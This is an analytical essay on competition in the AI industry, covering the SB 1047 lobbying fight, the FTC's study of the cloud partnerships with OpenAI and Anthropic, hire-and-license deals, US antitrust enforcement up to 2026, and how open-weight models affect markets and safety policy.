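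KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the bill. OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier AI raised national security questions, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It preferred federal policies to "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that engineers would leave California.

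OpenAI said almost nothing about what the safety duties would cost or which of them it could not meet, and it supported the bill's focus on safe development. Altman had recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, as Wiener reminded Lofgren, and a licence would have been a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047. Congress was not close to passing a single federal regime in 2024, though OpenAI might sincerely have preferred one.

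Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. After the August amendments, Amodei described the bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposed version. He told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". He expected that Anthropic and other large labs could manage the burden and that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers. He still worried about the audit rules and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. A year later, the company endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

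Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, supported SB 1047, a decision he described as a "tough call". Some employees of leading AI companies disagreed with their employers about the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) describes a statement in which they called it "feasible and appropriate" for those companies to do safety testing.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

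The lobbying record is evidence against the idea that large firms designed SB 1047 to keep out rivals. Anthropic shaped the bill, but it mainly asked for fewer duties and for weaker enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. A company trying to keep out start-ups would more likely have asked for stricter rules or a lower threshold.

Anthropic still fits the capture theory best. SB 1047 would have required protocols similar to those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had, so complying would have cost more for developers without them. But the $100 million test meant that the rivals Anthropic could have hurt this way were mostly other well-funded labs.

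The bill could have reduced competition even though the companies opposed it. Suppose a rule costs a large developer $50 million a year but also drives out a rival, which is worth $30 million a year to the developer. The developer is $20 million a year worse off and will oppose the rule, but the market has one fewer competitor. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long competed with large technology companies, feared in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would further consolidate AI in a few hands.

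Large firms can also gain influence after a law passes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how sincere campaigners can persuade legislators to impose controls, which industry lobbyists then reshape to serve their own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that policymakers need technical expertise and often have to get it from the dominant companies. SB 1047 carried this risk. Under the amended bill, a state agency would have set binding requirements for auditors. Amodei thought that AI companies knew better than most which safety practices worked, so the agency would probably have had to ask them.

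Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count such rules as capture when they result from industry influence and go against the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, research organisations and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

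Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening or would matter. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

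This gives only modest support to Wiener's side on the motives of large firms. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The figures count the interviews in which experts called a channel important, so they do not measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy had already been captured. The interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047 and did not test what the bill would have done to competition.

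*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), similarly found that large AI companies had resisted and undermined oversight, including by lobbying and by retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

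## The case that chips, cloud computing and capital concentrate the market

Antitrust officials and some legal scholars thought the AI market was already concentrated because frontier developers need chips, cloud computing and billions of dollars, and a few large firms control most of the supply. Several of those firms also build their own models. On this view, dropping a safety bill would not open the market, because a start-up would still have to rent its computing power from a competitor. The investors and founders who opposed SB 1047, by contrast, treated regulation as a leading threat to competition in AI.

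The market was already concentrated at the start of 2024, when US law put almost no safety duties on frontier developers beyond the reporting rules in executive order 14110. Safety rules therefore cannot explain that concentration, which supports part of this argument. New rules could still do harm, because the added cost could stop a developer that had barely raised the money for a training run.

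Two law professors made the argument in the most detail. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) complained that the debate over AI rules had paid little attention to market structure. Their longer article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024), traced the supply chain from chips to apps. By the estimates they collected, Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. TSMC manufactured Nvidia's chips, and only Samsung could make comparable ones. One Dutch company, ASML, supplied the machines that print the smallest circuits, at up to $200 million each. New AI apps appeared every day, but they ran on technology from these companies and the three large cloud providers.

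A supplier that competes with its customers may have a reason to hurt them that an ordinary supplier lacks. A start-up that rents chips from Google, for instance, may be training a rival to Gemini. Google could charge the start-up more, make it wait for chips or study what it does. That would cost Google some cloud revenue, so Google would benefit only if weakening a rival was worth more than the revenue it lost.

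### The FTC's study of three partnerships

At an FTC forum on 25 January 2024, Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025, said it was examining whether the largest cloud providers' investments in AI developers let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", Fortune (2024) reported. In a statement quoted on the FTC's technology blog, she said that new technologies can create new markets and healthy competition, and that the agency had to guard against tactics that closed off this opportunity.

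The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff chose these three because press reports suggested they were the largest. The agency used its section 6(b) power to demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. It asked the five companies for their contracts, their reasons for the deals, their internal analyses of competition and any records of influence over product launches, prices or hiring. The companies supplied material through September 2024.

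Google, one of the companies under study, publicly welcomed the inquiry. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company hoped it would expose firms with "a long history of locking-in customers". Google thus agreed that cloud providers could trap their customers, but it was referring to its rivals.

### How an investment returns as cloud spending

Federal Trade Commission staff found that the developers had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, which staff called circular spending. For example, if a provider invests $4 billion in a developer that agrees to spend $3 billion on the provider's cloud over five years, that $3 billion returns to the provider as revenue.

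1. The provider pays $4 billion and receives shares or a right to future profits.
2. The developer rents the provider's chips to train and run its models, and pays $3 billion for them.
3. Serving the developer costs the provider perhaps $2 billion in hardware, electricity and staff, so it earns $1 billion on the contract.
4. The provider keeps its stake, which has in effect cost it $3 billion.

A pension fund would have had to pay the full $4 billion for the same stake. The provider's advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, since it could have rented the same machines to someone else. But the provider also gains a very large customer that can't easily leave.

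Staff gathered these figures from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. Its five-year contract with Amazon was worth $4 billion, the same amount as Amazon's first round of investment.

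At least one of the companies had claimed publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract. Internal documents cast doubt on how separate the decisions were. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. A provider also noted that building data centres for its partner carried little risk, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

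Financing a customer's purchases isn't unusual in itself. Car makers lend customers the money to buy their cars, and that alone isn't generally thought to harm competition. The concern is that other firms can't match the offer. A smaller cloud company might have good machines at a fair price and still lose Anthropic's business because it doesn't have $4 billion to invest, and an ordinary investor has no chips to offer.

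### Exclusivity, switching costs and confidential information

The contracts gave the providers rights as well as shares and revenue. At least one entitled the provider's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. For more than three years, one person was a director of both companies. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. According to FTC staff, providers varied in how much they used their rights.

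Some terms limited what a developer could do with other companies. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, so OpenAI could not simply rent from Amazon when Microsoft ran short of machines. At least one contract required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not attract customers to its own service by launching a new model there first or offering a much better version.

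Leaving a provider is also slow and expensive for technical reasons. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Leaving is harder when the developer has written its software for the provider's own chips. A developer that relies on Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, has to change both its cloud and chips when it leaves. Some cloud companies also charge customers for moving their data out.

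The providers learned a great deal about partners that competed with them. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Providers could also obtain model specifications and training methods, and at least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. Engineers sometimes worked inside the partner company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work.

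Developers outside the partnerships may also reveal information to the cloud providers. All three providers run services that sell many companies' models alongside their own, and they can see which models sell. At least one used such figures in its business decisions. A small developer that needs these services to reach customers may therefore show Amazon or Microsoft which product to copy.

The most direct evidence of harm to small developers concerns access to chips. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power but couldn't commit to long contracts. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, which was leading to hoarding. Another document recorded the belief that only a few companies could scale past the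 best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to stay ahead.

These documents show what the companies believed and, for the start-ups, what one provider could not supply at the time. FTC staff did not know whether that provider's supply had since improved. Some partners paid much less than advertised prices, but staff couldn't tell whether they had a special deal or an ordinary bulk discount, because the study did not collect the prices that other large customers had negotiated.

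### What the study could not establish, and the two dissents

FTC staff did not claim to have shown that the partnerships reduced competition. They had material from five companies but none from the start-ups, smaller cloud providers and customers that the partnerships might have harmed. They made no finding about illegal conduct and offered no formal legal or economic analysis. They removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company wrote a revealing sentence.

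The five commissioners disagreed about section 5 of the study, where staff set out how the partnerships might affect competition in future. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, voted to publish the study because he thought Congress, the states and the public deserved to know how the deals worked, but he dissented from section 5. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

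Ferguson was right about the forecasts. Staff hedged most of them with "could" and "might", and admitted that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond their scope. But the documents about unserved start-ups and hoarding, which providers wrote at the time, are also in section 5 and are some of the best evidence in the study.

His wider position was consistent with both opposing safety rules like SB 1047's and seeing the partnerships as a danger. He wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology firms, and that hasty regulation could strangle it or drive it abroad. He also quoted his own earlier warning that a knee-jerk response would entrench the incumbents, much as Andreessen and Horowitz argued. But he wanted the FTC to stop those incumbents from taking control of AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat.

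Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined his statement and wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025). She thought the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products, which staff had not covered. She gave no example of such a term in the three partnerships.

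### Whether the partnerships reduced competition

The partnerships also helped two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, compete with their own backers. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, which a new developer could hardly have covered with ordinary venture funding. The partnerships provided money, discounted computing power, engineering help and a route to business customers. With this support, the two companies built models that competed with Google's Gemini and with the models that Amazon and Microsoft were developing. Without the deals, there might have been fewer frontier developers in 2024.

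Anthropic was in a better position than a company with a single backer because Amazon and Google both wanted its business, and it could use an offer from one to bargain with the other. OpenAI had less room to do this while Microsoft was its exclusive provider. How a partnership affects a developer's independence therefore depends on its terms, and a rule that treated all such deals alike would ignore differences in those terms.

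The internal documents suggest that the partnerships could either add or remove competitors. At least one provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough, in which case the deal would eventually add a competitor. But executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. If they then built less themselves, the deal may have removed a potential competitor.

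Settling the matter would require knowing what the five companies would have done without the partnerships. Perhaps OpenAI could have rented from several clouds with money from other investors. FTC staff noted that cloud providers were by far the largest source of funding and computing power for these developers, though not the only one. That makes such an arrangement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

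Success for OpenAI and Anthropic also did not make entry easier for the next company. One start-up complained that it had raised money for an idea and that OpenAI, with $13 billion of funding, was now pursuing the same thing. A journalist relayed the complaint at the FTC's forum, and the FTC quoted it on its blog. The partnerships seem to have increased competition among the leading companies while making it harder for others to join them. Both effects are plausible on the evidence, but the study did not measure either.

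Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that in early 2025 the small Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched or beat those of the US leaders with a fraction of the resources. Efficient methods can evidently make up for some lack of chips, which counts against the view that computing power decides everything. But an efficient developer still depends on suppliers for chips and a way to reach customers, and a rich rival can adopt the same methods.

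### Hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology

In 2024 large firms also found a way to obtain most of what a start-up had without buying it. The large firm hires the founders and many of the researchers, pays for a licence to the technology, and leaves the company in existence with whoever remains. There were three such deals in six months:

- In March, Microsoft made a deal with Inflection, whose chief executive became head of Microsoft AI.
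- In June, Amazon did the same with Adept, whose chief executive took over one of Amazon's AI units.
- In August, Google made a deal with Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion. The start-up's chief executive became one of three people in charge of the next Gemini model.

The form of the deal matters because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions, which gives the agencies a chance to object in advance. A licence and job offers may not count as an acquisition. If they don't, the agencies have to discover the deal, investigate it afterwards and argue that it was a merger in substance.

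Large technology companies had long made purchases that the rules did not require them to report. In 2021 the FTC counted 616 unreported transactions by five of them over about a decade. In 2024 the firms could, for the first time, absorb well-known AI start-ups this way.

These deals can benefit researchers, who are free to change jobs, and investors, who get money back from a company that might otherwise have failed. But customers may lose an independent developer, and the talent moves to an already large firm. Even the venture capital firm Accel described the trend as "Big Tech consolidating AI talent".

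FTC staff linked the revival of such arrangements partly to tougher merger enforcement. If they are right, regulators' strictness about acquisitions, which Andreessen and Horowitz had criticised, pushed some buyers towards deals that are harder to review. That could justify either loosening merger control or extending it to these deals.

### What competition authorities and scholars proposed

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four competition authorities in the US, the UK and the European Union published *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), which named three dangers. A few companies might control chips, computing power, data and expertise. Firms with power in older digital markets might extend it into AI, for instance by controlling the services that bring AI to users. Partnerships might let major firms "undermine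 or coopt competitive threats".

The authorities recommended fair dealing, products that work with one another, and real choice for businesses and consumers. They also promised to examine whether deals between incumbents and newcomers were "sidestepping merger enforcement". The statement created no new law, and each authority remained free to decide its own cases.

The officials promised to scrutinise any claim that making products work together requires sacrificing privacy or security. A dominant developer could use safety as an excuse to keep rivals out of its systems. But some such claims may be true, for example when outside access makes it easier to steal a model's weights, and a competition authority would need technical help to tell which claims are true.

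Narechania and Sitaraman doubted that antitrust cases would be enough. A case takes years, deals with one company's conduct after the harm has begun, and has to satisfy doctrines that courts have narrowed over four decades. They preferred rules that shape the market in advance, like those the US has long applied to networks and utilities:

- Structural separation forbids a company to operate in two connected markets. Google might have to choose between renting out computing power and selling AI models.
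- Nondiscrimination and open-access rules oblige a supplier to serve all customers on comparable terms. Amazon could not give Anthropic chips on terms that it refused to a similar developer.
- Interoperability rules require products to work together, so that a developer could move its software from one cloud to another with less rewriting.
- A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones.
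- Cooperatives are firms that belong to their users. A group of universities or small developers might own a computing cluster together.

The authors argued that such rules would encourage innovation, because app makers could build on a supplier's service without fearing that the supplier would favour its own products. This is plausible for app makers, but the effect on new frontier developers is less certain. A cloud provider required to offer everyone the same terms would have had less reason to put billions into OpenAI or Anthropic. Separation might therefore have made the cloud market fairer while shrinking the model market, at least at first.

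SB 1047 included modest versions of two of these ideas in its uniform pricing rule and its CalCompute cluster. The federal counterpart to CalCompute was the National AI Research Resource. Executive Order 14110 directed the National Science Foundation to pilot it, and the pilot opened in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing power, data, models and training. A university group could use it to test a model it could not afford to run on a commercial cloud.

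But the pilot did little to reduce dependence on the large suppliers. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google contributed to it, and it served research and education rather than start-ups that wanted to train commercial frontier models. A public cluster would have to be vastly larger to change competition at the frontier, and the government would probably have to buy Nvidia's chips to build it.

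### US enforcement up to autumn 2026

The FTC, which had been studying partnerships involving Microsoft and other companies, opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). Officials asked rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue, Holmes reported in *Microsoft's AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*.

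Ferguson became chair of the FTC in 2025, after the change of president, and continued the investigation. About a third of the agency's questions were about AI, Fortune (2025) reported, and one concern was that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own work after deciding to invest in OpenAI. The agency was also examining whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review while gaining control over OpenAI's direction, according to Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Prove into Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft said it was cooperating. Continuing the investigation was consistent with Ferguson's earlier objection, which was to speculation in a study and not to investigating a particular company.

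In early 2026 the FTC sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The agency was still collecting evidence two years after its first orders on the partnerships, which supports Narechania and Sitaraman's point that antitrust is slow. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and both of Anthropic's partnerships in 2024, and had closed all three by the time FTC staff published their study.

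The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible dangers to consumers rather than competition, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC had also begun to examine whether companies designed hire-and-license deals to escape review, according to 许 in *规避反垄断审查？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had called the deals mergers in disguise and asked both agencies to investigate.

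The Justice Department was already investigating the largest example, a deal between Nvidia and Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and other executives. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) put the deal's value at $17 billion. The department wanted to know whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

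That would be hard to prove, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Antitrust cases usually depend on who controls a company, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology without gaining control of it. Groq still exists and could license its technology to others, but it may be a much weaker competitor without the people who designed its chips. Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. The Justice Department could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing, but observers did not expect it to undo the deal.

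The Justice Department is reportedly investigating Nvidia's $13 billion acquisition of Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*.

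## The case that open models keep the market competitive

Supporters of open weights argued that letting start-ups download models kept parts of the AI market competitive, even though few firms could afford to train a frontier model. A start-up can download an open-weight model the day its developer publishes it, whereas antitrust cases take years. The supporters' main worry about competition was that a safety law might lead developers to keep their weights private.

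### What a start-up gains from downloaded weights

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made this case to founders at Y Combinator in July 2024. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) argued that open weights let a young company spend its money on products instead of training, and free it from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". For example, a company that makes software for lawyers could download a model and fine-tune it on contracts. It would pay for engineers, data and rented machines, but not for the original training run.

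A start-up that builds on an open model would also depend less on the model's developer. The developer of a closed model can raise its API price, retire the model or cut off a customer that has begun to compete with it. A start-up that has the weights can keep using the same version and move it to another cloud provider. It can also run the model on its own machines, so a hospital could use the model without sending patient records to the developer.

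Open models can limit what closed developers charge, even for customers that never use an open model. Suppose a start-up pays a closed developer $100,000 a month, and running an open model would cost it $30,000. The closed model's higher quality is worth $50,000 a month to the start-up. The start-up should pay at most $80,000 for the closed model, so the developer has to cut its price or lose the customer. If the closed model improves until its advantage is worth $150,000, the limit rises to $180,000. The cost of switching would raise the limit further. Open models therefore hold prices down mostly when they are nearly as good as closed ones.

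FTC staff had published a statement on open-weight models about two weeks before Khan spoke. They expected the models to encourage innovation and competition and to reduce costs. According to Jung in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, staff also noted that models running on a consumer's own device could improve privacy. Staff based much of this on the history of open-source software. The comparison is imperfect because most open-source software can run on a laptop, while a large model needs expensive chips every time somebody uses it. Khan acknowledged that the software industry's definition of "open source" does not translate neatly to AI.

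### Firms that use models and firms that train them

Open weights give more direct help to firms that use models than to firms that want to train them. A company that downloads Meta's Llama gets a finished model, but not the chips, researchers or money it would need to train a better one.

The federal government's main study of open weights drew the same distinction. Executive Order 14110 had called for a Commerce Department report on them, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) prepared it. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It announced its recommendations on 30 July (NTIA, 2024).

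NTIA said in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the study's chapter on markets, that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because developers would still need computing power and other resources. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA put the cost of Meta's chips at more than $7 billion. The proposed budget for the National AI Research Resource, the public computing programme, was $2.6 billion over six years.

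NTIA was more hopeful about companies that build on models, and found that "downstream applications may generally become more competitive". Its examples included chatbots, search engines and legal software. But it said the benefits would depend on whether companies could also get training data, computing power and skilled staff, and it called the overall effect on concentration uncertain.

The executive summary of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) says that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". The evidence in the competition chapter supports this claim for apps but gives it little support for frontier training. Much of that evidence came from comments by companies and advocacy groups with a stake in the outcome, and the chapter does not measure how open models had affected prices or the number of new firms.

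NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was. If 500 start-ups sold chatbots built on Llama, customers would have many to choose from, but all 500 companies would depend on Meta for new models, and most would rent machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. As the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA, those cloud providers had no duty to host open models. They could also make outside models more expensive or harder to use than their own.

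Open developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve theirs. Their users also modify the models in many different ways, which makes economies of scale harder to achieve. NTIA added that reliance on open models might reduce the incentive to pay for expensive research. But open weights let academics and non-profits do research they could not otherwise afford, and some of it may help future entrants.

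### Marginal risk and the decision not to restrict weights

The main safety objection is that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. People can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. They run it on their own machines, so the developer can't cut off their access and often can't see what they are doing. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

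Supporters of open weights reply that closed models aren't secure either. Users can trick them into giving forbidden answers, and some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through an API, which can weaken the safeguards. NTIA accepted this but found that open models had far fewer safeguards overall.

NTIA looked at marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, smaller models and other existing technology. If an open model explains how to grow a bacterium and a library book explains it equally well, the marginal risk is close to zero. But it may be large if the model can also correct a beginner's failed experiments and closed models refuse to. The test helps legislators avoid blaming open models for dangers that would exist without them.

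A weakness of the marginal-risk test is that its baseline moves. Each new open model may add only a little to the abilities of the last one, so each release can look acceptable while the total risk becomes serious. A regulator using the test would also need to compare each release with an older baseline.

NTIA considered three policies, which it set out in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*:

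- restrict the publication of weights;
- monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond;
- accept or promote openness.

The agency chose to monitor open models because the evidence did not show that restrictions were appropriate in 2024, or that they never would be. A ban would also have made it harder to learn more. The agency wanted the government to keep encouraging innovation in open models in the meantime.

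NTIA's *Recommendations* describe how the monitoring would work. The government would first collect evidence through research, audits and tests, with compulsory audits where it had the authority. For each danger, it would choose a warning sign, a threshold and a set of possible responses. The warning sign for biological weapons, for instance, might be how much a model helps untrained people plan an experiment. If officials found that a model crossed the threshold, they could restrict access to its weights, require a licence before release, or take other measures, such as controlling the materials an attacker would need.

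Closed models were important to this plan because they usually gained new abilities first. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best during that period because nobody can remove an ability from models that people have already downloaded.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to match closed ones, according to the notes to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said that Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

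The sooner open models catch up with closed ones, the more they limit prices, but the less time the government has to prepare for a dangerous ability. A policy that delayed open models to gain time would weaken the competitive pressure on closed developers.

NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its decision to wait was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but it depended on officials building that capacity before the models improved.

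### Why a large company gives a model away

Training an open model costs as much as training a closed one. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, told NTIA that funding was the main obstacle and that this funding could "disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals".

Meta could afford to publish Llama partly because it makes its money from advertising. OpenAI sells access to its models and would lose more by giving them away. A free model may also draw customers away from Meta's rivals that charge. Outside developers improve the software around the model at no cost to Meta. Meta can also earn licence fees, and NTIA cited a report that it would charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2.

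A free model can also hurt small model developers. A start-up that has spent $50 million training a mid-sized model will struggle to sell access to it if customers can download a similar one for free. Companies that build apps then pay less, but fewer companies compete to develop models.

Khan warned founders about "open-first, closed-later" strategies, in which a company uses openness to attract developers and then shuts them out once it is dominant. Her example was Facebook, which let outside developers build apps that worked with its network and later restricted those that challenged it, according to the FTC's lawsuit against Meta. She also pointed out that a licence could forbid people to use published weights to compete with their owner.

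Facebook could cut off apps built on its platform because they needed continuing access to its network. A start-up that has already downloaded an open model is less exposed, since it can usually keep running the model even if the developer publishes nothing more. But it would lose future versions, and an old model might not be good enough for long. That risk is smaller when several developers publish weights. According to NTIA, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Stability AI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had all done so by 2024, though developers did not always publish their best models.

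In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) doubted that openness would do much to reduce market concentration. They found that people used the word "open" for very different things, often as marketing. Even the most open systems were hard to reuse because training and running them took so much computing power. They also argued that technology companies had learned to use open source to "entrench dominance by setting standards of development", with outside contributors supplying free labour. In a later Nature article, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), they complained that claims about open AI often overlook the industry's concentration.

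Open weights alone don't give a newcomer the means to train a frontier model. But a company that only wants to run a model needs far less computing power and can choose among suppliers. Cloud providers may profit whichever model it picks. When Microsoft offered Llama 2 on its cloud in 2023 despite its investment in OpenAI, a spokesperson said that a choice of models would help make Microsoft "the go-to cloud platform for AI work". Open weights can thus increase competition among models while strengthening cloud providers.

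### SB 1047 and modified copies

California's SB 1047 applied to both open and closed models, but critics thought it would favour closed ones because it made developers guard against harm from copies modified by other people. A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it can inspect their data, watch for misuse and close accounts. A company that publishes its weights has none of these controls. The bill would have required it to make the model safe before release, even though strangers could remove the safeguards afterwards. Its lawyers might well have advised it to keep the weights private. Start-ups would then have had fewer good models to download, as Lofgren had warned.

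TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes new technology regulation, made a stronger claim to the FTC. Its *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024) said SB 1047 would create a state agency to license open-weight models and would severely punish "well-meaning entrepreneurs whose models are misused". This exaggerated the bill, which would have required an auditor's certificate but no state licence. Penalties would have depended on whether the developer had broken its own duties, and the developers covered would have spent over $100 million on computing power. TechFreedom preferred to rely on the FTC's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices.

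The bill's sponsors had told Lofgren that developers could still publish any model that passed careful tests. The open models that start-ups already relied on would also have stayed outside the bill, because even the most advanced models of mid-2024 were well below its compute threshold. These answers deal with most ordinary releases, but they are less convincing for a future open model close to the frontier, because a test before release might miss what the model could do after fine-tuning. The bill probably would have favoured closed developers in such a case, because they can correct a mistake after release. Its supporters could defend that difference on safety grounds, but it would still have hurt competition. How much depended on how often tests would leave serious doubt, which nobody knew in 2024.

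### Federal policy on open weights up to December 2026

Federal support for open models continued after the change of president. The White House encouraged them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. That September, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, said that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). Like Khan, Slater added the condition that the model had to be truly open.

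In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which developers would give the government early access to certain frontier models. Officials described the details to companies in August and exempted open models made by US firms (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested before release. People familiar with the plan expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

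This exemption favours open models, whereas critics of SB 1047 had feared that safety rules would favour closed ones. A closed developer may have to wait up to 30 days for the government to examine its model, but an open competitor can release immediately. The programme is nominally voluntary. But in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can no longer safely refuse to take part.

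The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it covers the models that nobody can recall after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet offer the abilities of the best US closed models, which is one defence of the exemption. *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that open and closed models have different security properties, so treating them identically would add paperwork without equal protection.

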